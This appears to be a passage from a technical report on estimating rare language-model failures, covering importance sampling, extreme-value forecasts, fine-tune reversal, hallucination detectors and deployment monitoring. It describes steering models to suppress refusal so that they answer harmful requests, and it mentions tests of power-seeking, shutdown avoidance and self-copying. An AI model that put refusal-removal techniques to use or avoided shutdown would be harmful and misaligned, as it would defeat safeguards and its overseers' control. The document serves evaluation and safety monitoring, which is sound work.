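Suppose the tester draws 500 answers from the altered model, 100 of them fail, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate for the original model of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a test of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of showing no failures.

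The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate can be far off. The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for each of its words, so small differences build up. If the two models differ by 1% on every word, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 500-word answer differ by a factor of about 145. A few answers may then have very large weights.

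In the example, one failure might have a weight of 0.04 while the other 99 have weights that add up to 0.01. The estimate would still be 1 in 10,000, but 80% of it would come from one answer. Statisticians check for this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 100 if all the failures have equal weights, and about 1.6 with the weights above.

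The altered model therefore has to fail often while staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues made their altered model by activation steering, which changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it generates text. For harmful requests, they weakened a pattern in those numbers that is associated with refusing. They could also blend the altered model with the original, or have the altered model generate the first few words and the original generate the rest. They used a tenth of the requests to find the combination that gave the most stable estimates.

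With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked these estimates against direct sampling of 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to check rates much lower than that. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 answers contain only about ten failures, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting.

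### The test on hallucinations

Angell and colleagues ran a separate experiment on hallucinations with two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 harmless questions that were likely to make a model hallucinate. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an imaginary animal. Llama replied once that it could find no reliable information, but in another answer it gave the animal a Latin name and placed it in the coastal waters of the Indo-Pacific.

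To build the altered models, the researchers collected answers under two sets of instructions, one encouraging the model to hallucinate and the other asking it to be helpful. They kept the coherent answers that matched their instructions, averaged the model's internal activity for each group, and used the difference between the averages to push the model towards hallucinating. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if both scores were at least 50.

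For both models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, judged against a reference of 10,000 direct answers per question. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 5% as many samples as direct sampling for harmful answers, hallucinations and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). But the advantage was smaller for hallucinations than for sycophancy, because the models hallucinated much more often on these questions and direct sampling already measures common events well. The 5% figure is therefore best read as applying to rare failures in general, since the hallucinations in this experiment were not very rare.

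The judge also did not distinguish hallucinations by severity, so the experiment measured all kinds, including ones that would rarely count as major, such as an invented octopus. To use the method on clinical notes, a hospital would have to build a new steering direction from hallucinated notes and find a judge that can recognise them, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

An accurate estimate for one input may be a poor guide to similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several factors of ten. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the rewording most likely to elicit one, it was 28%. If only one user in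 1,000 chose that wording over the original, those users would receive nearly all the harmful answers. A tester therefore needs estimates for many inputs and a way to predict the failure rates of untested ones.

### Forecasting the riskiest input

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of a modest number of test inputs to forecast the highest probability among many more inputs. Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, from a few decades of records, how high a river might rise in a century.

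The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of every test input and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of inputs above it falls in roughly a straight line as the score increases. The tester fits a line through the ten highest scores and extends it to the share that matters in deployment, which is 1 in 100,000 for a deployment of 100,000 inputs.

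Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.01. For these minimum probabilities, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a factor of two-thirds. The line implies that −ln p is multiplied by two-thirds again each time the fraction of inputs becomes ten times smaller.

| Share of inputs above the threshold | −ln p | Threshold p | Source |
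|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |

If the hospital had these test results, it could expect the riskiest of its 100,000 monthly inputs to fail about 13% of the time. Multiplying the raw probabilities by ten at each step would have given 10% and then an implausible 100%, which is one reason to transform them first. The 13% is a typical value rather than an upper bound, because a deployment of 100,000 inputs has a 63% chance of including at least one that exceeds the 1-in-100,000 threshold.

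The forecast doesn't give the failure rate directly either. On this curve, the 1,000 riskiest inputs of the month would produce about five failures. The other 99,000 all have elicitation probabilities below 0.001, so they could add anywhere from zero to nearly 99 failures. To estimate the total, the tester has to combine the forecast for the riskiest inputs with the measured probabilities of the rest.

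### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance and used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings in their main comparison.

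A factor of ten is a wide margin, which in the hospital's case would stretch from 1.3% to certainty. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the margin must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, where a large ratio is still a small absolute difference.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for someone deciding whether to release a system. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

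In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single step and doesn't require sampling any answers. A hallucination can take many forms, so a tester would usually have to sample. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers per request, and its forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

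The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so there is no direct evidence for forecasts beyond that ratio. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work further out, and it may, but a hospital with 1,000 test inputs would pass the tested range after about a million inputs, or ten months of use. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and did not study what happens when the inputs change. None of their experiments measured hallucinations. The experiments covered dangerous instructions and multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

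In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain mathematically why the forecasts go wrong. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overestimate risk in typical cases, which is the safer error and agrees with the 34% above. The forecast can be too low when the test misses a rare group of inputs on which the model fails often.

The garbled records described earlier are such a group. If they make up one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a month of 100,000 inputs will include about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary records, and the line through them contains no information about garbled ones.

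Schwarzer and Niekum also measured several properties of real chatbot conversations, including the length and toxicity of replies. The extreme values followed very different patterns depending on the property and the amount of data. A straight line may therefore fit one type of failure and not another. They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. This reduced forecast errors in two small demonstrations, one with a language model that had to keep a password secret and one with a simulated agent that had to avoid hazards on a grid.

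### Reversing a fine-tune

Developers often reduce a failure by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the right behaviour. If the fine-tune works, the failure may become too rare to measure, so the developer can't tell how well it worked. In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz published a way round this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Their method pushes the model in the opposite direction from the fine-tune until failures are common, measures the failure rate there, and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model.

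The main example used the model Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare two secret codes in a way that takes the same time whatever the codes are. An attempt failed if it used an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of a secret. In 2,000 attempts, the original model usually never failed, and neither did the fine-tuned one. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

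ALE begins by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. It then samples from an artificial model defined by

ln P_α(word) = ln P_before(word) + α × [ln P_before(word) − ln P_after(word)] + constant

"Before" and "after" refer to the fine-tune, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original and favour outputs that the fine-tune made less likely.

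The next step is to choose α. A low value produces too few failures to measure. If α is too high, nearly every output fails, so the failure rate levels off and its trend can no longer be used to estimate the rate at −1. ALE measures how much the outputs change across a range of values, which doesn't require anyone to grade them, and picks a value at which failures are probably common but still increasing steadily.

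Only then does the tester grade a batch of outputs, typically 1,024. In the example, α was 4.5 and 124 of the outputs failed, or 12.1%. ALE also needs the slope, meaning how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. It gets this from the same batch by calculating how much more or less likely each failed output would become if α changed slightly, and averaging the results. The estimate for the fine-tuned model is then

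(failure rate at 4.5) × e^(−5.5 × slope)

where 5.5 is the distance from 4.5 back to −1. If the slope were 1.6, the result would be about 1 in 55,000. If it were 1.5, the result would be about 1 in 32,000. A small error in the slope grows over the distance, and a trend that bends along the way adds further error.

Despite this, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct sampling. The lowest of those rates was a few failures in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 29 were for short expressions like the one above, and 12 were for whole functions from a test of secure programming.

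The functions are more relevant to hallucinations, because they could fail in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with importance sampling on the same outputs. In one case, the altered model's outputs included none of the ways the fine-tuned model actually failed. Importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 77, while ALE overestimated it by 31%. In another case, where the altered model reproduced 90% of the real failures, importance sampling overestimated the rate by 32% and ALE by a factor of five.

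A tester would not know in advance which situation applied, because finding out requires the direct count that both methods are meant to avoid. The sensible course is to calculate both estimates, as ALE does, and to distrust them if they differ widely. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because both estimates use the same batch of failures.

The method has limits that matter for a hospital. It needs a fine-tune that affects the failure being measured. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test hallucinations, and all the evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code. A program could recognise those failures automatically, which is rarely possible with a false statement in a clinical note.

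Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used a similar extrapolation earlier, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They mixed Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer refuses requests, graded outputs at several points between the two, and fitted a line. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts to distinguish harmful requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. This is an easier task than estimating a rate.

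### Retraining the model, or copying promising answers

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes *iterative unalignment*, a form of importance sampling that retrains the altered model. The training rewards the altered model for moving towards the failure and penalises it for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven.

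Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing in the output. The true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately from ordinary outputs, even if the word never appears in them, so they could check estimates as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such an event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across the events.

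The training needs a signal that increases as the model gets closer to failing. For a single word, this is the word's probability, but there is no equally obvious signal for hallucinations. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to train on a necessary condition for the failure. A developer worried about invented doses could perhaps train the copy to mention doses more often, and have a judge decide which ones were invented.

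Weighted ensemble sampling samples from the original model without altering it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from simulations of molecules. The model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure and drops some of the others. The copies of a partial answer split its weight. For example, if a partial answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.001, and if three of them fail, they add 0.003 to the estimated failure rate.

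The estimate is correct on average even when the method guesses badly which partial answers are likely to lead to a failure, but bad guesses make it vary more from run to run. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, counting a toxic story as a failure. For one prompt, the true rate was about 1 in 80,000. The average of 40 runs with a good setting was within about 1% of that, but the spread between runs was larger than the rate itself. That setting was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When the method judged partial stories only by how toxic they already were, it was less efficient than direct sampling.

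Its main advantage is that testers can reuse the outputs if they later change what counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity after sampling, the best version of their method still gave an estimate within about 1% of the new rate. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on failures under the old definition. Hospitals may well need to reuse outputs in this way, since reviewers often disagree about which hallucinations are major. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests, but not hallucinations.

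*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly edits an answer and keeps the edits that move it towards the rare event, but Yang and colleagues found that this method never reached the rarer events in their tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) look for more efficient ways to distinguish a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time from one that succeeds 99.999%, on tests that are nearly too easy for them.

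### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on how much access the tester has to the model. Many hospitals rent a commercial model and see only its outputs. Some services also provide token probabilities, the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment. Developers and anyone who runs an open model also have the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

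| Method | Access needed | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Outputs | Harmful requests, sycophancy, hallucinations |
| Extreme-value forecast | Outputs; token probabilities make it cheaper | Dangerous instructions, power-seeking and similar choices |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Ability to pause and resume answers; works better with internal activity | Toxic stories, harmful requests |
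| ALE | All token probabilities before and after a fine-tune | Insecure code |
| Importance sampling with steering | Weights | Harmful requests, sycophancy, hallucinations |
| Iterative unalignment | Weights | Particular words, profanity |

Importance sampling with steering is the only method beyond direct counting that has been tested on hallucinations, and that test had 20 questions.

A hospital with access only to a system's outputs could generate 100 answers to each of its 1,000 test inputs and have a judge model flag possible hallucinations for experts to check. This would reveal inputs that lead to hallucinations, say, 5% of the time, which checking one answer per input would usually miss. It would not be equivalent to testing 100,000 different inputs, because answers to the same input are related.

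A test of 1,000 inputs with 100 answers each may be too small for a forecast. Suppose every input fails once in 10,000 answers on average. The test's 100,000 answers would contain about ten failures, probably on ten different inputs. Each of those inputs would have an estimated elicitation probability of 1%, which is 100 times too high, and a line fitted to those ten values would be meaningless. The overall count of 10 in 100,000 would be a much better estimate of the failure rate. Forecasting makes sense only when there are enough answers per input to tell the riskiest inputs apart.

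Token probabilities help most when the hospital can specify the failure in advance. For instance, it could calculate how likely the model is to write "no known allergies" at a certain point in a note about a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. This calculation needs no sampling and can detect very small probabilities. But it covers only that wording, and the model could make the same mistake in many other words. ALE needs the probability of every possible next word from two versions of the model, which is more than most commercial services offer.

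When the weights are available, importance sampling with steering is the natural starting point for estimating hallucination rates. It can also save a great deal of expert time. In the earlier example, experts would read 500 answers, whereas with direct sampling they would have to read about a million to find as many failures. A hospital without access to the weights could ask the developer to do the sampling and send the outputs to the hospital's own reviewers.

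### What can make all the estimates wrong

All these methods estimate how often a judge would call an answer a failure, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimates. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the estimate for the original model will tend towards at least one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. The judge may also perform differently on the altered model's answers. A model pushed towards hallucinating may do so blatantly, and a judge that catches those errors could miss the original model's subtler ones. Testers should measure the judge's sensitivity on both models' answers.

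The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. A reader commenting on Pernice and Aranguri's article gave an example. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The altered model says "numbskull" often but almost never "buffoon". Extrapolating from the altered model would give a rate of about one insult per million answers, but the original model's actual rate is 11 per million.

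The same could happen with clinical notes if the altered model mostly invented doses while the original mostly invented referrals. The altered model's outputs would not reveal the problem, and the weights could look even, because failures missing from the sample receive no weights. One check is to alter the model in two unrelated ways, for example by steering it and by fine-tuning it on bad notes, and see whether the estimates agree. Another is to confirm that the altered model reproduces the kinds of hallucination that earlier tests or users found in the original.

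An estimated failure rate of zero may only mean that the method found no failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often random inputs make small models produce a particular word. Some estimators often returned zero for events that had a small but nonzero probability. An estimator that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, and another did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Underestimating the failure rate is usually the worse error when someone is deciding whether to release a medical system.

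Finally, most of these methods take the input as fixed. An elicitation probability of one in a million for one letter does not guarantee that the probability will be as low for the next, as the rewordings of the harmful requests showed. To estimate a failure rate, the hospital has to apply the method to a random sample of real inputs and average the results, and it will still miss risky inputs too rare to appear in the sample. If it adopts a new letter template or starts accepting scanned records, it has to draw a new sample and repeat the estimate.

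## What monitoring can detect in deployment

Every estimate made before release depends on a guess about which inputs the system will receive. Once people are using the system, its operator can check outputs on real inputs for as long as the system runs. But there are far too many outputs for experts to read them all.

Suppose a company runs a system that writes a million clinical notes a day for many hospitals. About 1 in 10,000 notes contains a major hallucination, which is about 100 a day, but the company doesn't know this failure rate. Its experts can review 500 notes a day, which at ten minutes each is work for about ten people.

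### Random audits

The simplest use of those experts is a random audit of outputs from deployment. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a daily sample of 500 contains 0.05 failures on average, so the company will find one about every 20 days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the experts must review 30,000 outputs, according to the zero-failure formula, which takes about 60 days. By then the system has produced about 6,000 failures. If the reviewers catch only 70% of major hallucinations, reaching a 95% chance takes about 86 days.

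A random audit is slow, but it has an advantage over any test before release because it samples real traffic in the right proportions, including the garbled records and rare kinds of patients that a test set may lack. Sixty days of auditing with no major hallucinations found would put an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on their rate across all uses of the system in that period.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

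A detector is a program that flags outputs likely to contain a hallucination. Suppose the company has one that catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good notes (a specificity of 99%). Each day it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 10,000 of the 999,900 good notes, so fewer than one in 100 flagged notes is a real failure.

The detector is still very useful. If the experts review 500 alarms a day instead of 500 random outputs, they find four or five failures a day instead of one every 20 days. The company can study these failures and fix their causes.

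The company can learn almost nothing about the failure rate from the number of alarms, however. Chance alone makes the daily count of false alarms vary by about 100, so if the failure rate doubled, the 90 extra true alarms would look like an ordinary day's variation. The correction described earlier for a judge model's errors doesn't solve this, because a mistake of 0.01 percentage points in estimating the detector's specificity would change the corrected estimate by about 110 failures a day, more than the true number. Experts would have to grade about a million outputs to measure specificity that precisely.

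### How well current detectors work

Studies often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

One kind of detector splits an output into claims and checks each against a source. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. The checker flagged claims 606 times across four search settings, each run three times. The researchers reviewed every flag, and a practising internist confirmed the ones they counted as hallucinations.

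Of the 606 claims the checker flagged, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong. A further 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Most of the hallucinations were small shifts, such as a wrong cut-off value or a recommendation stated too strongly, which are hard to spot but can still change a treatment.

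The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the expert confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true sensitivity was probably lower, because the list of 59 contains only hallucinations that at least one run flagged.

Source checkers can raise many false alarms in conversation. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested detectors on a legal chatbot. Two standard source checkers caught 97% to 98% of hallucinations, but only about 30% of their alarms were correct. They flagged harmless suggestions and questions because no source supported them. A detector designed to ignore such remarks caught 81% of hallucinations, and 55% of its alarms were correct.

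A second kind of detector needs no source. It runs the same question through the model several times and measures how much the answers disagree, on the theory that invented details vary while known facts stay the same. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models. Measuring disagreement among five answers had an AUC of 0.638, and the best method, asking the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUC of 0.688. Three of the six detectors, including a judge model, tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a company that used one of them without testing it would tend to send correct answers to its experts for review.

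Larger models may give more useful signals, but disagreement among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. For example, 43% of the invented package names described earlier appeared in all ten repetitions of a request.

Probes are small classifiers that read the numbers passing between a model's layers while it writes. They need almost no extra computation and can flag a likely hallucination mid-sentence. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On medical questions the probe had not seen in training, it caught 71% of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of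 the real ones.

That 10% false alarm rate applies to each name or date, and a clinical note contains many. If a note has 20 of them and the false alarms are independent, the probe will flag at least one in 88% of notes with no hallucinations. The company could raise the threshold, but the probe would then miss more hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues also did not design their probes to find statements that contradict a supplied document, which are the main concern when a system summarises a consultation.

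Probes may need retraining for each use. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a probe that read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.974 on the type of medical question it was trained on, but only 0.585 to 0.709 on three other sets.

Judge models range from nearly useless to very good. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on conversations about Korean finance, half of which contained a planted hallucination. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best balance between misses and false alarms. It caught 84% of the hallucinations, and 88% of its alarms were right.

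The 88% depends on the even split in the test. It implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of good answers. At that rate, the note-writing company would get 111,000 false alarms a day. The table applies the same calculation to other detectors, including two that *HalluPeer* tested on real reviews of scientific papers.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | False alarms per real one at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
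|---|---|---|---|
| The company's detector (assumed) | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, peer reviews | 85% | 0.3% | 35 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Korean finance | 84% | 11% | 1,300 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, peer reviews | 100% | 22% | 2,200 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower false alarm rate than the company's hypothetical detector, and newer models may do better still. But it caught 17 of 20 hallucinations and raised only three false alarms, and with so few cases the true false alarm rate could plausibly be more than twice the measured rate. Nobody has shown that the result holds for clinical notes.

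Judge models may also be less reliable on work done in many steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carried out industrial maintenance tasks. A judge model found hallucinations in 79% of 225 runs and human reviewers found them in 68%, but they agreed only moderately on which runs contained them (kappa 0.456). The best classifier trained to detect hallucinations had an AUC of 0.689.

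### Sampling the outputs that nobody flagged

If the company reviewed only alarms, it would never learn which failures its detector misses. The example's ten missed failures a day follow from the assumed 90% sensitivity, and the real number could be much higher for some types of error. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors in the size of a number. A detector with similar miss rates could catch nearly all invented referrals but miss almost half of the wrong doses.

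The company therefore has to draw two random samples, one from the flagged outputs and one from the unflagged ones. The combined estimate is

failures ≈ (flagged outputs × share of flagged sample that failed) + (unflagged outputs × share of unflagged sample that failed)

The cardiology study shows how this works with real numbers. To find out what the checker had missed, a second judge reviewed 300 of the claims that the checker had accepted, and disputed 11. The internist then graded all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong (27%), as were two of the 89 (2.2%). Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

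(11/300) × 27% + (289/300) × 2.2% ≈ 3.2%

Simply counting 5 errors in 100 claims would have given 5%, because the sample contained far more than its share of disputed claims.

Applying the 3.2% rate to all 14,274 accepted claims gives about 450 missed errors, compared with the 284 the checker flagged. That would mean the checker caught only about 39% of the hallucinations. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval runs from about 95 missed errors to 963, or a sensitivity of 75% down to 23%.

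The best way for the note-writing company to divide its 500 daily reviews depends on its goal. The table shows typical results after 30 days. For the two split designs, the last column is the sum of the estimated failures among flagged outputs and the upper bound on failures among unflagged ones.

| Daily reviews | Failures found in 30 days | Failures a day that the result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
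| 500 at random | 1 or 2 | about 320 to 420 |
| 400 alarms, 100 unflagged | about 107 | about 1,080 |
| 100 alarms, 400 unflagged | about 27 | about 340 |

Reviewing mostly alarms finds many more failures to repair, but it gives the weakest limit on the total number of failures. After a month under that plan, the experts have reviewed only 3,000 unflagged outputs. Even if all of them are clean, the failure rate among the other 29.7 million could still be 0.1%. The last plan finds far more failures than a plain random audit and gives a similar limit.

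The company could get a tighter estimate by measuring the detector's sensitivity with planted errors. If the detector catches 90% of them and there are 90 true alarms a day, the system makes about 100 errors a day. This assumes that the planted errors are of the same kinds as the real ones, which the company can check only by reviewing a sample of unflagged outputs.

Outputs can be divided into more than two groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups them by how confident the model said it was. The estimate is valid even if the confidence figures are inaccurate, as long as experts sample at random within each group and weight the groups correctly. Inaccurate figures only make the grouping less useful. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly has a judge model rate every output and experts rate a subsample. The experts rate more outputs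 of the kinds for which the judge predicts their ratings poorly.

### Checking every day without crying wolf

A company that monitors its system will check the results every day, and each check is another chance for random variation to resemble a problem. Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for this. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect on rankings of AI models, using six simulated models that were equally good. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly declared a difference in 30% to 51% of runs when the analyst checked 200 times, but in under 4% with a single planned check. A test designed for repeated checking was wrong in 1.6% of runs with 200 checks.

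Many of these tests work like a gambler's account. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, use one to monitor question-answering systems. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, on every audited output, that the system fails more often than it should. The account changes according to

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (M − b)]

M is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The allowance b is the highest acceptable failure rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the output.

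With b at 1 in 10,000 and λ at 1, each clean output multiplies the wealth by 0.9999 and each failure roughly doubles it. If the true rate is at or below the allowance, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely to become large. In that case, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. The company can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

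Suppose the failure rate doubles to 2 in 10,000 on the day the test begins. With a random audit of 500 outputs a day, the wealth takes over five months on average to reach 20, and the system produces about 30,000 failures in that time. If the company instead applies the test to 500 reviewed alarms a day, with the allowance set to the usual share of alarms that are real, the test detects the doubling after about two days.

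The fast version works only if the detector catches the new failures. If the extra 100 failures a day are wrong doses that the detector can't recognise, the alarms won't change, and the company will again need five months or more to detect the increase. A drop in false alarms could also mislead the company, because the share of alarms that are real would rise without any new failures.

Users with fewer outputs need longer to detect an increase. The hospital from the earlier examples, with 100,000 outputs a month, would need most of a month to notice the same doubling even if experts read every note.

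After a long period without a rise in failures, this kind of test takes longer to detect one. If the failure rate stays at the allowance for a year of random audits, the gambler's wealth will typically shrink to under 1% of its starting value, and a later doubling of the failure rate would take over a year to show. Change-point methods address this by looking for a shift at an unknown date. One of the oldest, CUSUM, resets the wealth to one unit whenever it falls below that. With these resets, false alarms will eventually happen, so the designer chooses the average time between them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point methods for deployed models because users, documents and models change over time.

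The alarm detects only failure rates above the allowance, b. If the company sets b at 0.1% because that was the upper bound from its test before release, a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% will never trigger the alarm, because the doubled rate is still within the promised limit.

A judge model can speed up such tests without making them less trustworthy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines judge labels with random human audits, and its results stay valid whenever they are checked. This guarantee comes from the audits, so a bad judge only increases the number of human labels needed. The method remained valid in an experiment where all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases.

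### When the system changes

An upper bound from an audit applies only to the version that produced the outputs. If the company replaces the model after 30,000 clean outputs, the count for the new version starts from zero. After one clean day, the bound for the new version is 0.6%, compared with 0.01% for the old one. A company that changes its model every month will never collect 60 days of audits on any version.

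Changes to the prompt or the documents have the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its Claude models to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the models worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. A new document, such as a new guideline edition, can also make a previously correct answer wrong, as the 37 cardiology claims from other editions show.

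Dubey and Huo measured the effect of switching models without recalibrating the system. Their system returns a set of possible answers to each exam question, and a miss is a set that leaves out the right one. They aimed for a miss rate of at most 10%. After a switch to a weaker model, the miss rate was 8.9% if they recalibrated the system on new data from that model, and 15.4% if they kept using the old model's data.

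Their gambler's account continues through such changes. This is legitimate because it tests whether every version so far has stayed within its own allowance, which is set from new data for each version. The recalibrations also have to share one error budget, because if 100 independent calibrations each have a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one almost certainly will be.

In the main experiment, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without one. Those systems failed on roughly one question in ten, and the experimenters had the right answer to every question. A company looking for one bad note in 10,000 has far fewer failures to detect and no right answers to check the notes against.

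An operator that rents a model, such as a hospital, can receive an update without being told, and different users may get different versions. If the operator stores the model version, prompt and documents with every output, reviewers can compare failures before and after a change. Asking the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of its replacement also helps.

### What monitoring has found in practice

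Few published studies measure hallucination rates in working systems. Cho and colleagues, some of whom work for the Korean online bank KakaoBank, report a rate from a field test of a deployed financial chatbot. Human assessors judged 2,265 of its answers and marked 960 as errors. Experts inspected 434 of these errors and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 errors gives about 495 hallucinations, or an estimated 21.9% of the answers judged.

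Some of the 224 would not count as hallucinations under the definition used here, because 11 were refusals to answer questions that the documents did cover and 21 missed the point of the question. Without those two groups, the estimate is about 19%. But the estimate also assumes that the 1,305 answers the assessors passed contained no hallucinations. If 5% of them did, the original 21.9% would rise to about 25%. Rechecking a sample of the passed answers would have tested this assumption.

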